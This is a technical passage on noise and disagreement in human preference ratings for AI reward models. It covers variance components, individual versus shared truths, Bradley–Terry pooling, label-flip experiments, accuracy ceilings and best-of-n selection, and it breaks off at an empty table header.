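Making responses more different won't necessarily raise agreement either. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues wanted responses that would reveal differences in people's values, but ordinary sampling rarely produced them. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four responses to an everyday prompt included at least one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses representing diverse values raised this to 60%. Someone who mentions struggling with a loss might then see one reply that draws on faith and another that is secular.

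Raters are likely to have firm but opposite preferences between those two replies, so the added variance is mostly rater-by-response. In the earlier example, the variance components were 0.50 for response, 0.20 for rater-by-response and 0.30 for residual. If more varied responses raised the rater-by-response component to 0.80 and the others stayed the same, one person would make the same choice on two occasions 80% of the time, up from 75%, while agreement between two different people would fall from 67% to 60%.

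## When disagreement is not error

Under classical test theory, each response has one true score, so a rater's lasting taste for certain responses counts as error. That makes sense if the taste is a bad habit, but raters can hold different standards that are equally correct. A programmer and a beginner who prefer different explanations of recursion may both be right about which one helps them. Barbara Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls such differences "human label variation". Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right.

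How much this matters depends on whose judgement counts as J. In the previous section's example, the responses themselves accounted for 50% of the variance in raters' impressions and lasting individual taste for 20%. Averaging over many raters removes individual taste. That helps if J is the population's average view, but it discards needed information if the policy should serve each user by their own standard. A reward model that reproduced the population average perfectly would have a correlation of √(0.50 / 0.70) = 0.85 with one person's settled view. By Sheppard's formula, it would match that person's preference between two responses 82% of the time, and more ratings from other people couldn't raise that figure.

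### One truth per item or one per rater

Chew and colleagues write both views as equations. If there is a shared truth, the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t is

label = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is error from the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the rater's lasting bias and σᵢⱼₜ is situational noise, such as a lapse of attention. The illustrations come from fact-checking. Two raters mark a false claim about coffee curing depression as unverifiable (β), one rater repeatedly rejects a true claim about vitamin D (ρ), and another labels a claim about Venus correctly once and wrongly once (σ).

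If each rater has their own truth, μⱼ becomes

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how rater i interprets item j. One person might find "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time and another never, without either making a mistake. The other errors remain, because a rater who considers sarcasm offensive but keeps failing to spot it is wrong even by their own standard. Chew and colleagues call the fourth component relational alignment, since raters with similar interpretations should tend to accept each other's labels.

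Labels alone can't separate all these terms. If every rater misjudges an item in the same way, β is the same for all of them and can't be distinguished from part of μ. This is the familiar gap between J and V. A stable but unusual label might reflect a different standard or a lasting misunderstanding.

### Asking annotators to judge each other's reasons

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on VariErr, the sentence-inference dataset from the first section, whose labels aren't preferences. Its four annotators also explained their labels, which is unusual. Two months later, the same four people saw everyone's labels and explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense, so they could reject their own earlier work.

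When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, items varied more than annotators did. The first section wrongly described the standard deviation of 0.22 as variation between rounds of labelling. It measures variation between two ways of scoring the same original label, one of which also uses the explanation, so it is poor evidence about situational noise.

When an error instead meant that annotators later rejected their own explanation, errors barely varied between items (a standard deviation of 0.05) but varied a great deal between annotators (1.19). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from consensus, but only 0.68 times the odds of a self-rejection. Chew and colleagues infer that people found their own choices on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. This inference may be partly circular, because an item could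 count as ambiguous because someone stood by an unusual label.

Their diagnostic for choosing between the two views models how likely one annotator, the judge, is to accept another's label and explanation:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + item + judge + labeller + labeller–judge pair

| Source of variation | Variance | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | Some items confuse everyone |
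| Judge | 1.16 | Some people accept fewer explanations |
| Labeller | 0.02 | Some people's explanations win less acceptance |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 | Some people accept each other's reasoning more than others' |

Assuming that everyone shares one true value for each item suits tasks where the item variance far exceeds the other sources of variance. If most of the variance lies between people and between pairs of people, it is more suitable to assume that each person has their own true values.

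Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe VariErr better, but the result looks more mixed. Judges could differ in strictness even if they all accepted one truth. The pair component, the clearest sign of different standards, is only a quarter the size of the item component. In four of the 16 pairs, people judged their own work, which they may have been readier to accept. Four annotators are also too few to estimate any differences between people precisely. Chew and colleagues caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as relying on overlapping words.

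### Why raters prefer different responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of responses from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 where raters disagreed about which was better, and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
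| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Another prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53.

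The table supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the responses usually differed in ways reasonable people could disagree about. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, with moderate agreement (a kappa of just under 0.6). Without repeat ratings, the data also can't show whether a rater's taste for detail is lasting or temporary.

Standard reward models don't reflect these divisions among raters. If they did, they would give similar scores to the two responses in a contested pair. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, combined across raters, and tested it on new pairs. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they had strong opposite preferences, and 0.86 where most called a tie.

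They also checked whether a small difference in reward could identify contested pairs. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller difference than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Every standard reward model scored between 0.40 and 0.49, and training on all the individual labels instead of the majority's choice did not really change the scores. A model that predicted a mean and a variance for each response reached 0.615 on MultiPref without losing accuracy, but that is still weak.

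### A score that fits neither group

Suppose 70% of raters are experts who value a concise answer two points above a detailed one, and 30% are beginners who value it two points below. Under the Bradley–Terry model, experts choose the concise answer 88.1% of the time and beginners 11.9%. The pooled data then show it winning

0.70 × 0.881 + 0.30 × 0.119 = 65.2%

of comparisons, and the reward model gives it a lead of ln(0.652 / 0.348), or 0.63 points. That describes a mild preference for concise answers, which nobody in the example has. Experts' preference is three times as strong, and beginners' runs the other way. Training the policy can then turn this mild preference into a nearly absolute one. With τ at 0.1, the odds of the concise answer over the detailed one grow by a factor of more than 500, for beginners and experts alike.

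Pooling can also rank the wrong response first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that including it makes the response one point worse for 80% of users and six points better for the other 20%. The average user gains 0.4 points. But the majority choose the response with the information only 27% of the time, so it wins 41% of all comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.34 points lower than that of the response without it. Raising the minority's benefit from six points to sixty would change these results very little, since they already choose the response with the information nearly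 every time.

### Preference learning as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. They prove that with hidden context, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating the others.

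The reason is visible in the fitting equation. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices, and at the maximum its derivative with respect to each response's score is zero. For every response a, this gives

sum over b of observed P(a beats b) = sum over b of predicted P(a beats b)

Each response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its observed one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of responses, so the scores rank responses in the same order as their observed average win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal coverage of all pairs and a model that can give any response any score, so the result holds only approximately for real reward models.

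*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of its 10 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model would rank red highest even though most of the five people rank blue first. If we drop green, which nobody ranks first, blue ranks highest because it beats red three to two. Developers can therefore change which response ranks first by changing which others they include in the comparisons.

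Averaging in this way rewards responses that most people find acceptable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason, besides any deliberate safety training, that chatbots can feel like "the safe average".

Pooling does no such harm when people's departures from the average view are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under a mild further condition, the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. Taste behaves like random error in this case. The result does not apply when some responses divide people more than others, as the Pell Grant answer does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

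*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives a limit on the damage. With utilities between 0 and 1, the best achievable average utility is at most

(β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β))²

times that of the Borda winner, where β measures how closely people's choices follow their utilities. The limit is 1.17 when β is 1 and 6.4 when β is 5. More consistent raters thus leave room for a larger loss. Inconsistency can be useful because someone who feels strongly chooses the same response more often than someone who barely cares, whereas perfectly consistent raters would produce identical records.

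Anthropic's helpful-harmless data offer a real test of pooling, because raters judged helpfulness in one half and harmlessness in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Harmful answer scores higher than safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
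|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Each specialised model did better than the combined model at its own task. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response, and judged responses by the low end of the range. This cut the share of harmful answers scoring higher to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. Using the low end worked well here because the divisive answers were often harmful, but it would also penalise a poem that half of readers love and half dislike.

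Such ranges are hard to learn from comparisons alone. In a model with normally distributed scores, choices depend on the difference between two means divided by the combined spread, so doubling every mean and every spread leaves the choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons can't determine both the means and the spreads, but that asking whether a response passes each of two fixed quality thresholds can. For example, if 84% of ratings place a response above 1 and 16% place it above 3, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. This spread still combines lasting differences between people with momentary error.

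### Separating noise from difference

One remedy for pooling is to fit a separate reward model, or at least a separate adjustment, to each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this presumes raters have stable preferences to fit. If some ratings are non-attitudes, a personalised model will mistake one day's chance answers for lasting preferences, and a few ratings per person won't do much to average them out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people often failed to repeat slight preferences three days later, so it modelled only strong ones, which left 291 of 821 judgements. The remaining data are cleaner but leave out the close calls.

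*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which data would show why raters disagree. Suppose raters split evenly between two responses. They might all be choosing at random, they might belong to two camps with fixed opposite views, or they might all think the responses are equal and guess because the form doesn't allow ties. Collecting one anonymous choice per person would produce the same data in all three cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that a broad class of estimators can't recover how widely preferences vary between users without information about who gave each label.

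Repeat ratings distinguish fixed camps from random choice. Code a choice of the first response as +1 and of the second as −1, and let m be one person's average choice over many repetitions. Two different people disagree with probability (1 − (average m)²) / 2, and one person disagrees with their own earlier choice with probability (1 − average of m²) / 2. Subtracting gives

disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = variance of m / 2

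If everyone chooses at random, people disagree with each other and with themselves 50% of the time, and the variance of m is zero. If half of them always choose one option and half always choose the other, people still disagree with each other 50% of the time but never with themselves, so the variance is 1, its maximum. A "no preference" option can distinguish random choice from hidden ties, where people have no preference but have to pick, whereas repeating the question can't.

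Estimating how much more often people disagree with each other than with themselves would take a great many ratings for each comparison, but it is feasible for a whole type of comparison. If people disagree with each other 37% of the time and with themselves 25% of the time, 400 independent pairs of ratings from different people and 400 pairs in which one person rates the same comparison twice would be enough to estimate the 12-point gap to within about six points.

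Asking people to repeat a comparison can also show how strongly they feel, which pooled votes hide. Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of repeats needed per user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between the models being ranked. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas with a simpler method it roughly quadruples the number needed. But in January 2024 the comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, fewer than three per user, and probably few of those were repeats of the same comparison. The theory also assumes that repeated choices are independent, which fails if people remember their earlier answers, and that people with equally strong feelings are equally consistent, which fails if some are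 naturally more decisive.

Saravanan and colleagues stress that a lasting difference isn't necessarily a legitimate one. A rater who always picks the response on the left will look perfectly stable unless the repeat comparison swaps the order. A stable misreading of "helpful" is harder to catch, but adapting the VariErr procedure to preferences could help. Raters would explain their choices and later judge anonymous reasons for both responses. Those who withdrew their own choice would have made an error by their own standard. Those who kept it while accepting the other side's reasons would more likely differ in taste. Reasons that relied on different meanings of "helpful" would point to a fault in the instructions.

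## From ratings to reward model: which errors training removes

Most preference datasets hold one rating per comparison, so there are no repeated ratings of a pair to average. Training a reward model still averages across comparisons, because it fits the same parameters to the whole dataset. If one rater clicks the wrong button on a tax question and another does so on a recipe, no single change to the parameters fits both mistakes, and they mostly cancel. But if both raters chose the more confident answer, the model learns to score confident answers higher, because that fits both choices.

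### A reward model with 1,000 weights

The simplest case to calculate is linear regression. Suppose a reward model describes each response by 1,000 independent features and scores it by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up. Value depends on accuracy alone, but the raters' stable judgement also rewards a confident tone:

J = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.6 × tone

With every feature scaled to a variance of 1, J has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.80 with V. Nobody cares about the other 998 features, but training has to estimate their weights too. Each rating is J plus random error. Agreement of 63% between raters implies that the ratings have a reliability of 0.40, so the errors have a variance of 1.5. With n ratings of different responses, each fitted weight has a standard error of about √(1.5 / (n − 1,001)).

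| Source of the score | Weight on tone | corr(J, R) | corr(V, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, for comparison | – | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Model fitted to 2,000 ratings | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Model fitted to 10,000 ratings | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Model fitted to 100,000 ratings | 0.60 ± 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Model fitted to 1,000,000 ratings | 0.60 ± 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With 2,000 ratings, the model is no better than a single rater. Each weight is off by only about 0.04, but the errors across 1,000 weights add up. By 10,000 ratings, most of that error has gone and the model tracks J much better than any rater does. The weight on tone stays close to 0.60 throughout. It is already fairly precise while the model as a whole is still poor, so a bias that all raters share can be among the first things a reward model learns.

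The random error averages out because it lies in the ratings, which are what the model predicts. Random error in the features would instead shrink the fitted weights towards zero, however much data there is. The numbers in the table are only illustrative, because real reward models are nonlinear, start from a language model, learn from choices rather than scores, and may be unable to represent J exactly.

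### What random error still costs

Noisier ratings mean that more data is needed for the same result. In the example, the ratio of error variance to true variance is 1.5 at a reliability of 0.40 and 0.25 at a reliability of 0.80. Once ratings far outnumber features, the less reliable raters therefore have to supply about six times as many ratings. The effect on accuracy may be small, however. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from the summarisation study that doubling the dataset raised accuracy by 1.1%. At that rate, six times as much data would raise accuracy by about 3%.

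Under the Bradley–Terry model, random error also shrinks the differences between rewards. Suppose a fraction f of labels flips at random. A response that would have won with probability p now wins with probability

f + (1 − 2f) × p

If f is below 50%, the better response still wins more than half the time. The lead that best fits the recorded choices is smaller, though, and large leads shrink the most:

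| True lead, in reward points | Fitted lead, 10% flipped | Fitted lead, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 |

Random label flips also keep the trained policy closer to where it started. When τ, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.5, a two-point reward lead multiplies the odds of the better response by 55, but by only 3.5 if 30% of labels flip. A developer could restore the factor of 55 by lowering τ to about 0.16, but a five-point lead would then multiply the odds by only 200, compared with about 22,000 without flips. No single τ corrects both leads, and a disastrous response still looks only slightly worse than a mediocre one.

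If all pairs are compared equally often, label flips at a constant rate at least preserve the ranking of responses, because they pull every response's average win rate toward one half by the same proportion.

Random label flips can change how the reward model ranks answers if some kinds of comparison have more flips than others. Suppose that tidying an answer's layout is worth one point and correcting a subtle factual error is worth three. Raters notice layout easily, so only 10% of those labels flip, but 40% flip when the difference is the factual error. If the data compare each improved answer with the original, the fitted reward model scores the tidier answer 0.78 points above the original and the corrected answer only 0.37 above it. The model therefore ranks the tidier answer first, and more ratings with the same flip rates would not correct the ranking.

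Noise that varies between raters can have the same effect. Suppose half of raters prefer response A and choose it 90% of the time, while the other half prefer B just as strongly but are more careless and choose it 60% of the time. A wins 65% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score A higher, matching the more careful group's preference.

### Experiments that flip labels

In 2024, Shen and colleagues named the robustness of reward models to wrong labels "noise invariance". They flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy. The researchers described performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels were wrong.

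The lower figure, 78.9%, is a larger loss than it appears because guessing scores 50%. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave 55% and remove three-quarters of the advantage over guessing. Keeping 95.4% would leave 67% and remove only a sixth of the advantage. The largest loss occurred in a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, while a version of the same model that had already been through chat training kept 92.7%.

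As the formula predicts, the models' probabilities for winning responses moved towards 50% as more labels were flipped. On UltraFeedback, the models trained on the original labels had been overconfident, so this shift reduced the average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.183 to 0.086.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment on Anthropic's data with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 unaltered test pairs. Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The average margin by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were wrong for an 86-million-parameter model and about 33% for a 2-billion-parameter model. For small margins, the formula predicts halving at 25%. Developers who track only accuracy could therefore miss a large change in the scale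 of the rewards.

Wu also found that the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Averaging can't explain this increase, because random swaps don't favor any length. One plausible explanation is that a model relies more on whatever is easiest to learn when the labels carry less information about quality. If that holds for larger models, even random rating errors that affect all comparisons equally can become systematic errors in the reward model.

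Newer work has tested graded preferences as well as simple choices. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, where raters placed each preference on a seven-level scale. They replaced a share of the labels with random levels and tested the trained model on RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs.

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench accuracy |
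|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Only three of the seven levels lie on the wrong side of any given preference, so replacing half the labels with random ones puts about a fifth of all labels on the wrong side. The decline is still gentle. But small differences between runs deserve little weight, because the model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8% on the reasoning pairs, where its score should have been near chance.

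In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one level and found almost no effect, with an accuracy of 84.6% even when they moved every label. They call this "systematic shift" noise and conclude that their method is robust to annotators with miscalibrated standards. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the error is random in the sense used here. A systematic shift would have always moved labels towards, say, the longer response, and the model would presumably have learned to prefer length.

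Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) used a more realistic kind of noise in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. A gold reward model stood in for the rater, and it was more likely to mislabel a pair when the two responses were close in quality. Overall error rates ran from 5% to 38%. They compared Bradley–Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers, which learn to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better at higher error rates. Given the agreement rates in human data, the higher error rates are probably more relevant.

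Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is enough if a developer generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, as Sun and colleagues did in their tests. Training with a KL penalty also requires the differences between scores to be the right size, because they determine how far the policy moves.

These experiments support the claim that training removes much of the random error. They have little bearing on the biases that raters share, because none of them added an error that favoured one kind of response.

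### Easy and hard comparisons

Real errors aren't spread evenly across a dataset. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's labels against eight high-scoring reward models. For 39% of the harmlessness pairs and 21% of the helpfulness pairs, at most three of the eight models gave the human-preferred reply the higher score. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater preferred a reply that suggested talking to the dog to find out what it needed over one that recommended a bed and toys.

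Reward models can share biases, so a label isn't necessarily wrong when they all contradict it. Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people re-examine a sample. Among pairs where no reward model matched the original label and most of the new annotators also rejected it, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes. Many of the disputed harmlessness pairs instead contained two bad responses, and the original form had forced a choice between them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise reports that noise depends on the item, and its estimates for common datasets range from slight to nearly 50%. If error near 50% were purely random, the labels would contain almost no information about which response was better.

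*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested whether it is best to train only on pairs where raters agree, which might help if close comparisons produce most of the noise. It used the summarisation data, where several people had judged some of the pairs. On one pair about a road trip, 22 raters split 11 to 11, and on another all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, choosing one set for high agreement, one for low agreement, one to represent a spread of agreement levels, and one at random.

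The model trained on low-agreement pairs learned slowest and was the least accurate on 1,267 held-out comparisons. The one trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, ahead of the high-agreement model. Gooding and Mansoor then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation:

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
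|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The theory predicts the poor result for low agreement, since 2,000 near coin tosses contain little information. Gooding and Mansoor explain the advantage of a mixture by saying that a model learns only superficial lessons from pairs with an obvious winner, and subtler ones from harder pairs. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The last two models both trained on a mixture of agreement levels, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69. Such a large difference between similar datasets suggests that the results depend heavily on which 2,000 comparisons are chosen, so a repeat of the experiment might rank the top three models differently.

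Wu ran a related test, swapping 30% of the labels either on the pairs with the smallest reward margins (close pairs) or on those with the largest (clear pairs). Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. One would expect the reverse, because a label on a close pair carries little information, so swapping it should do little damage. Wu explains the result by arguing that close pairs drive a disproportionate share of the learning. But a clear pair with a swapped label should also have a strong influence, because a model that still predicted the original preference would be confidently wrong according to the new label. The result needs replicating before anyone uses it to design a dataset.

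A safer way to reduce noise is to collect comparisons with larger differences in quality. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the longer version of their work, Sun and colleagues calculate how often raters label a pair correctly if quality is normally distributed. This rate depends only on the raters' discernment multiplied by the standard deviation of quality. When that product is 1, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and when it is 2, they label 77.8% correctly. Doubling the standard deviation of quality therefore improves accuracy as much as doubling the raters' discernment.

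They suggest widening the spread by comparing answers to different prompts, which improved their reward models most when the answers to any one prompt were similar. However, the raters in that experiment were simulated, and people may struggle to judge whether a good poem is better than a mediocre answer about tax.

### Accuracy against its ceiling

Researchers often misestimate the accuracy ceiling that noisy test labels impose. A recent example is *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), in which three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound on accuracy. Because its own model reaches 65.7%, it concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

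But 71.4% is only how often the experts agree with each other. By the normal-curve formula, a perfect predictor of J would agree with one expert about 79% of the time, and at most 83% if the experts judge independently. With a ceiling of 79%, the model has covered a little over half the distance from guessing to the ceiling, rather than the almost three-quarters implied by a ceiling of 71.4%, so there may be much more left to learn than the paper suggests. The ceiling would be higher if the test labels were majority votes, which are less noisy.

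Zhu and colleagues likewise take a single designer's 74.1% match with the majority as the natural upper bound, but they add that a model can exceed it by consistently picking the likely majority choice on pairs where an individual would waver. They treat accuracy above 78% as a warning that test labels may have leaked into training.

A ceiling estimate is only as accurate as the agreement rate used to calculate it. The 63% agreement on Anthropic's data implies a ceiling of 72%, and Siththaranjan and colleagues' helpfulness model reached 72.6%, so it had apparently learned nearly everything it could. But when Wu asked 50 online participants to judge pairs from the same dataset, they matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. That would put the ceiling at 64%, well below the model's accuracy. Wu's participants were probably less reliable than the original raters, applied different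 standards or saw harder pairs.

The formula also works in reverse, which is useful when each comparison has only one vote. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on votes from a public chatbot arena, leaving out ties:

| Type of prompt | Comparisons | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
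| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Under the normal model, a model can match 87.5% of the mathematics votes only if two voters agree at least 83% of the time. The equivalent minimum for coding is 65%. Part of the gap between mathematics and coding in *DualEval* could therefore come from the voters, but the gap between the two reward models can't, because both were scored against the same votes.

Some benchmarks avoid the ceiling by fixing the right answer without a vote. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests reward models for AI-generated video on pairs that differ by a known intervention, such as using a weaker generator. People picked the expected video in 84% to 100% of pairs, depending on the intervention, and beat the best of nine reward models on every intervention. When raters in the same study compared the output of three video generators, they agreed on only 59.4% of pairs, which would cap a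 perfect model's score at about 68%.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) defines the better response by a rubric of what a particular user wants. The best reward model scored 75.9%, while a language model that could read the rubric scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Rater noise doesn't explain the difference. The paper attributes it to a fundamental inability of reward models to infer what users want. But a user's profile may not contain enough detail to reconstruct the rubric, in which case no model could close the gap without more information.

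### When no single score fits the choices

Even with unlimited ratings, a reward model can be wrong because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe how people choose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a simple condition under which it holds exactly. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the data contain response a as the winner with probability p⁺(a), and independently contain b as the loser with probability p⁻(b). The log-odds that a beats b are then

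log(p⁺(a) / p⁻(a)) − log(p⁺(b) / p⁻(b))

This is a difference between two scores, as the formula requires. The condition can fail, for instance, if developers make each winning response by editing the losing one.

If no set of scores fits, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In Pukdee and colleagues' test with artificial data, the predicted probabilities after 131,072 comparisons were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the formula was correct and 6.6 points when it wasn't. The fitted scores approached the best available ones in both cases, so the extra error came from the formula, not a shortage of data.

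A reward model's accuracy also depends on which comparisons developers collect. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model supplying the labels. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback but 74.0% after training on Anthropic's data. They attribute much of this gap to training comparisons that didn't cover the differences that mattered in the test.

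Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, offers a reason why human choices might break the formula. Two responses can be hard to compare because they are equally good, or because the difference between them is large but hard to notice. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as

default tendency + attention × true difference in reward

If attention is the same for every pair, it only rescales the rewards. If it varies, the best response can lose its place. Xing's example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters find it easy to see that B beats C, but A's advantages are subtle:

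| Comparison | Log-odds | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 2.0 | 88% |

Most raters choose the better response in every comparison, but A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so the fitted model ranks B first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over C should equal the sum of the log-odds of A over B and of B over C, which is 2.4, but the observed value is 0.4. Mathematicians use the term "cyclic component" for the part of the data that no set of scores can reproduce, although no rater here has cyclic preferences.

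Xing looked for a cyclic component in real data, using 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes, covering 74 pairs among 32 chatbots. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and rarely as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). The excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer may take the most attention.

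The component appears to be real, but it is small and its cause is uncertain. After allowing for sampling noise, Xing found that using a single score per chatbot lost about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. Xing notes that pooling different prompts and voters can create the same pattern. Carelessness can too. Flipping 30% of labels shrinks two one-point leads to 0.37 each, which add up to 0.74, but it shrinks the combined two-point lead to 0.63.

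More votes of the same kind wouldn't identify the cause. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward from attention and default habits, because many combinations of the three predict identical data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses the prompt and responses to estimate how likely each label is to have been flipped. Methods like this therefore depend on assumptions that can't be fully tested with the labels. The items in Xing's analysis were whole chatbots, each with hundreds of votes. But in reward-model training, as Sun and colleagues point out, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so there is no way to check whether a single score would fit.

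## From reward model to policy: selection for high scores and for error

A developer can use a finished reward model without further training by generating several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of responses. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so keeping the highest-scoring response selects for both quality and overrating.

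### The best of sixteen

The scores of the reward model in the earlier worked example correlate at 0.69 with value. If scores and values are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Value rises by 0.69 points on average for each point of score, as the regression line described earlier shows, so the chosen response is about 1.22 standard deviations better than a typical one. With a perfect reward model, it would be 1.77 standard deviations better on average.

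The rest of the score is error, which has a weight of √(1 − 0.69²), or 0.72. The chosen response is therefore also 1.28 standard deviations above average in error, so selection has raised error slightly more than it has raised quality.

| Responses (n) | KL divergence | Score of the chosen response | Its value | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
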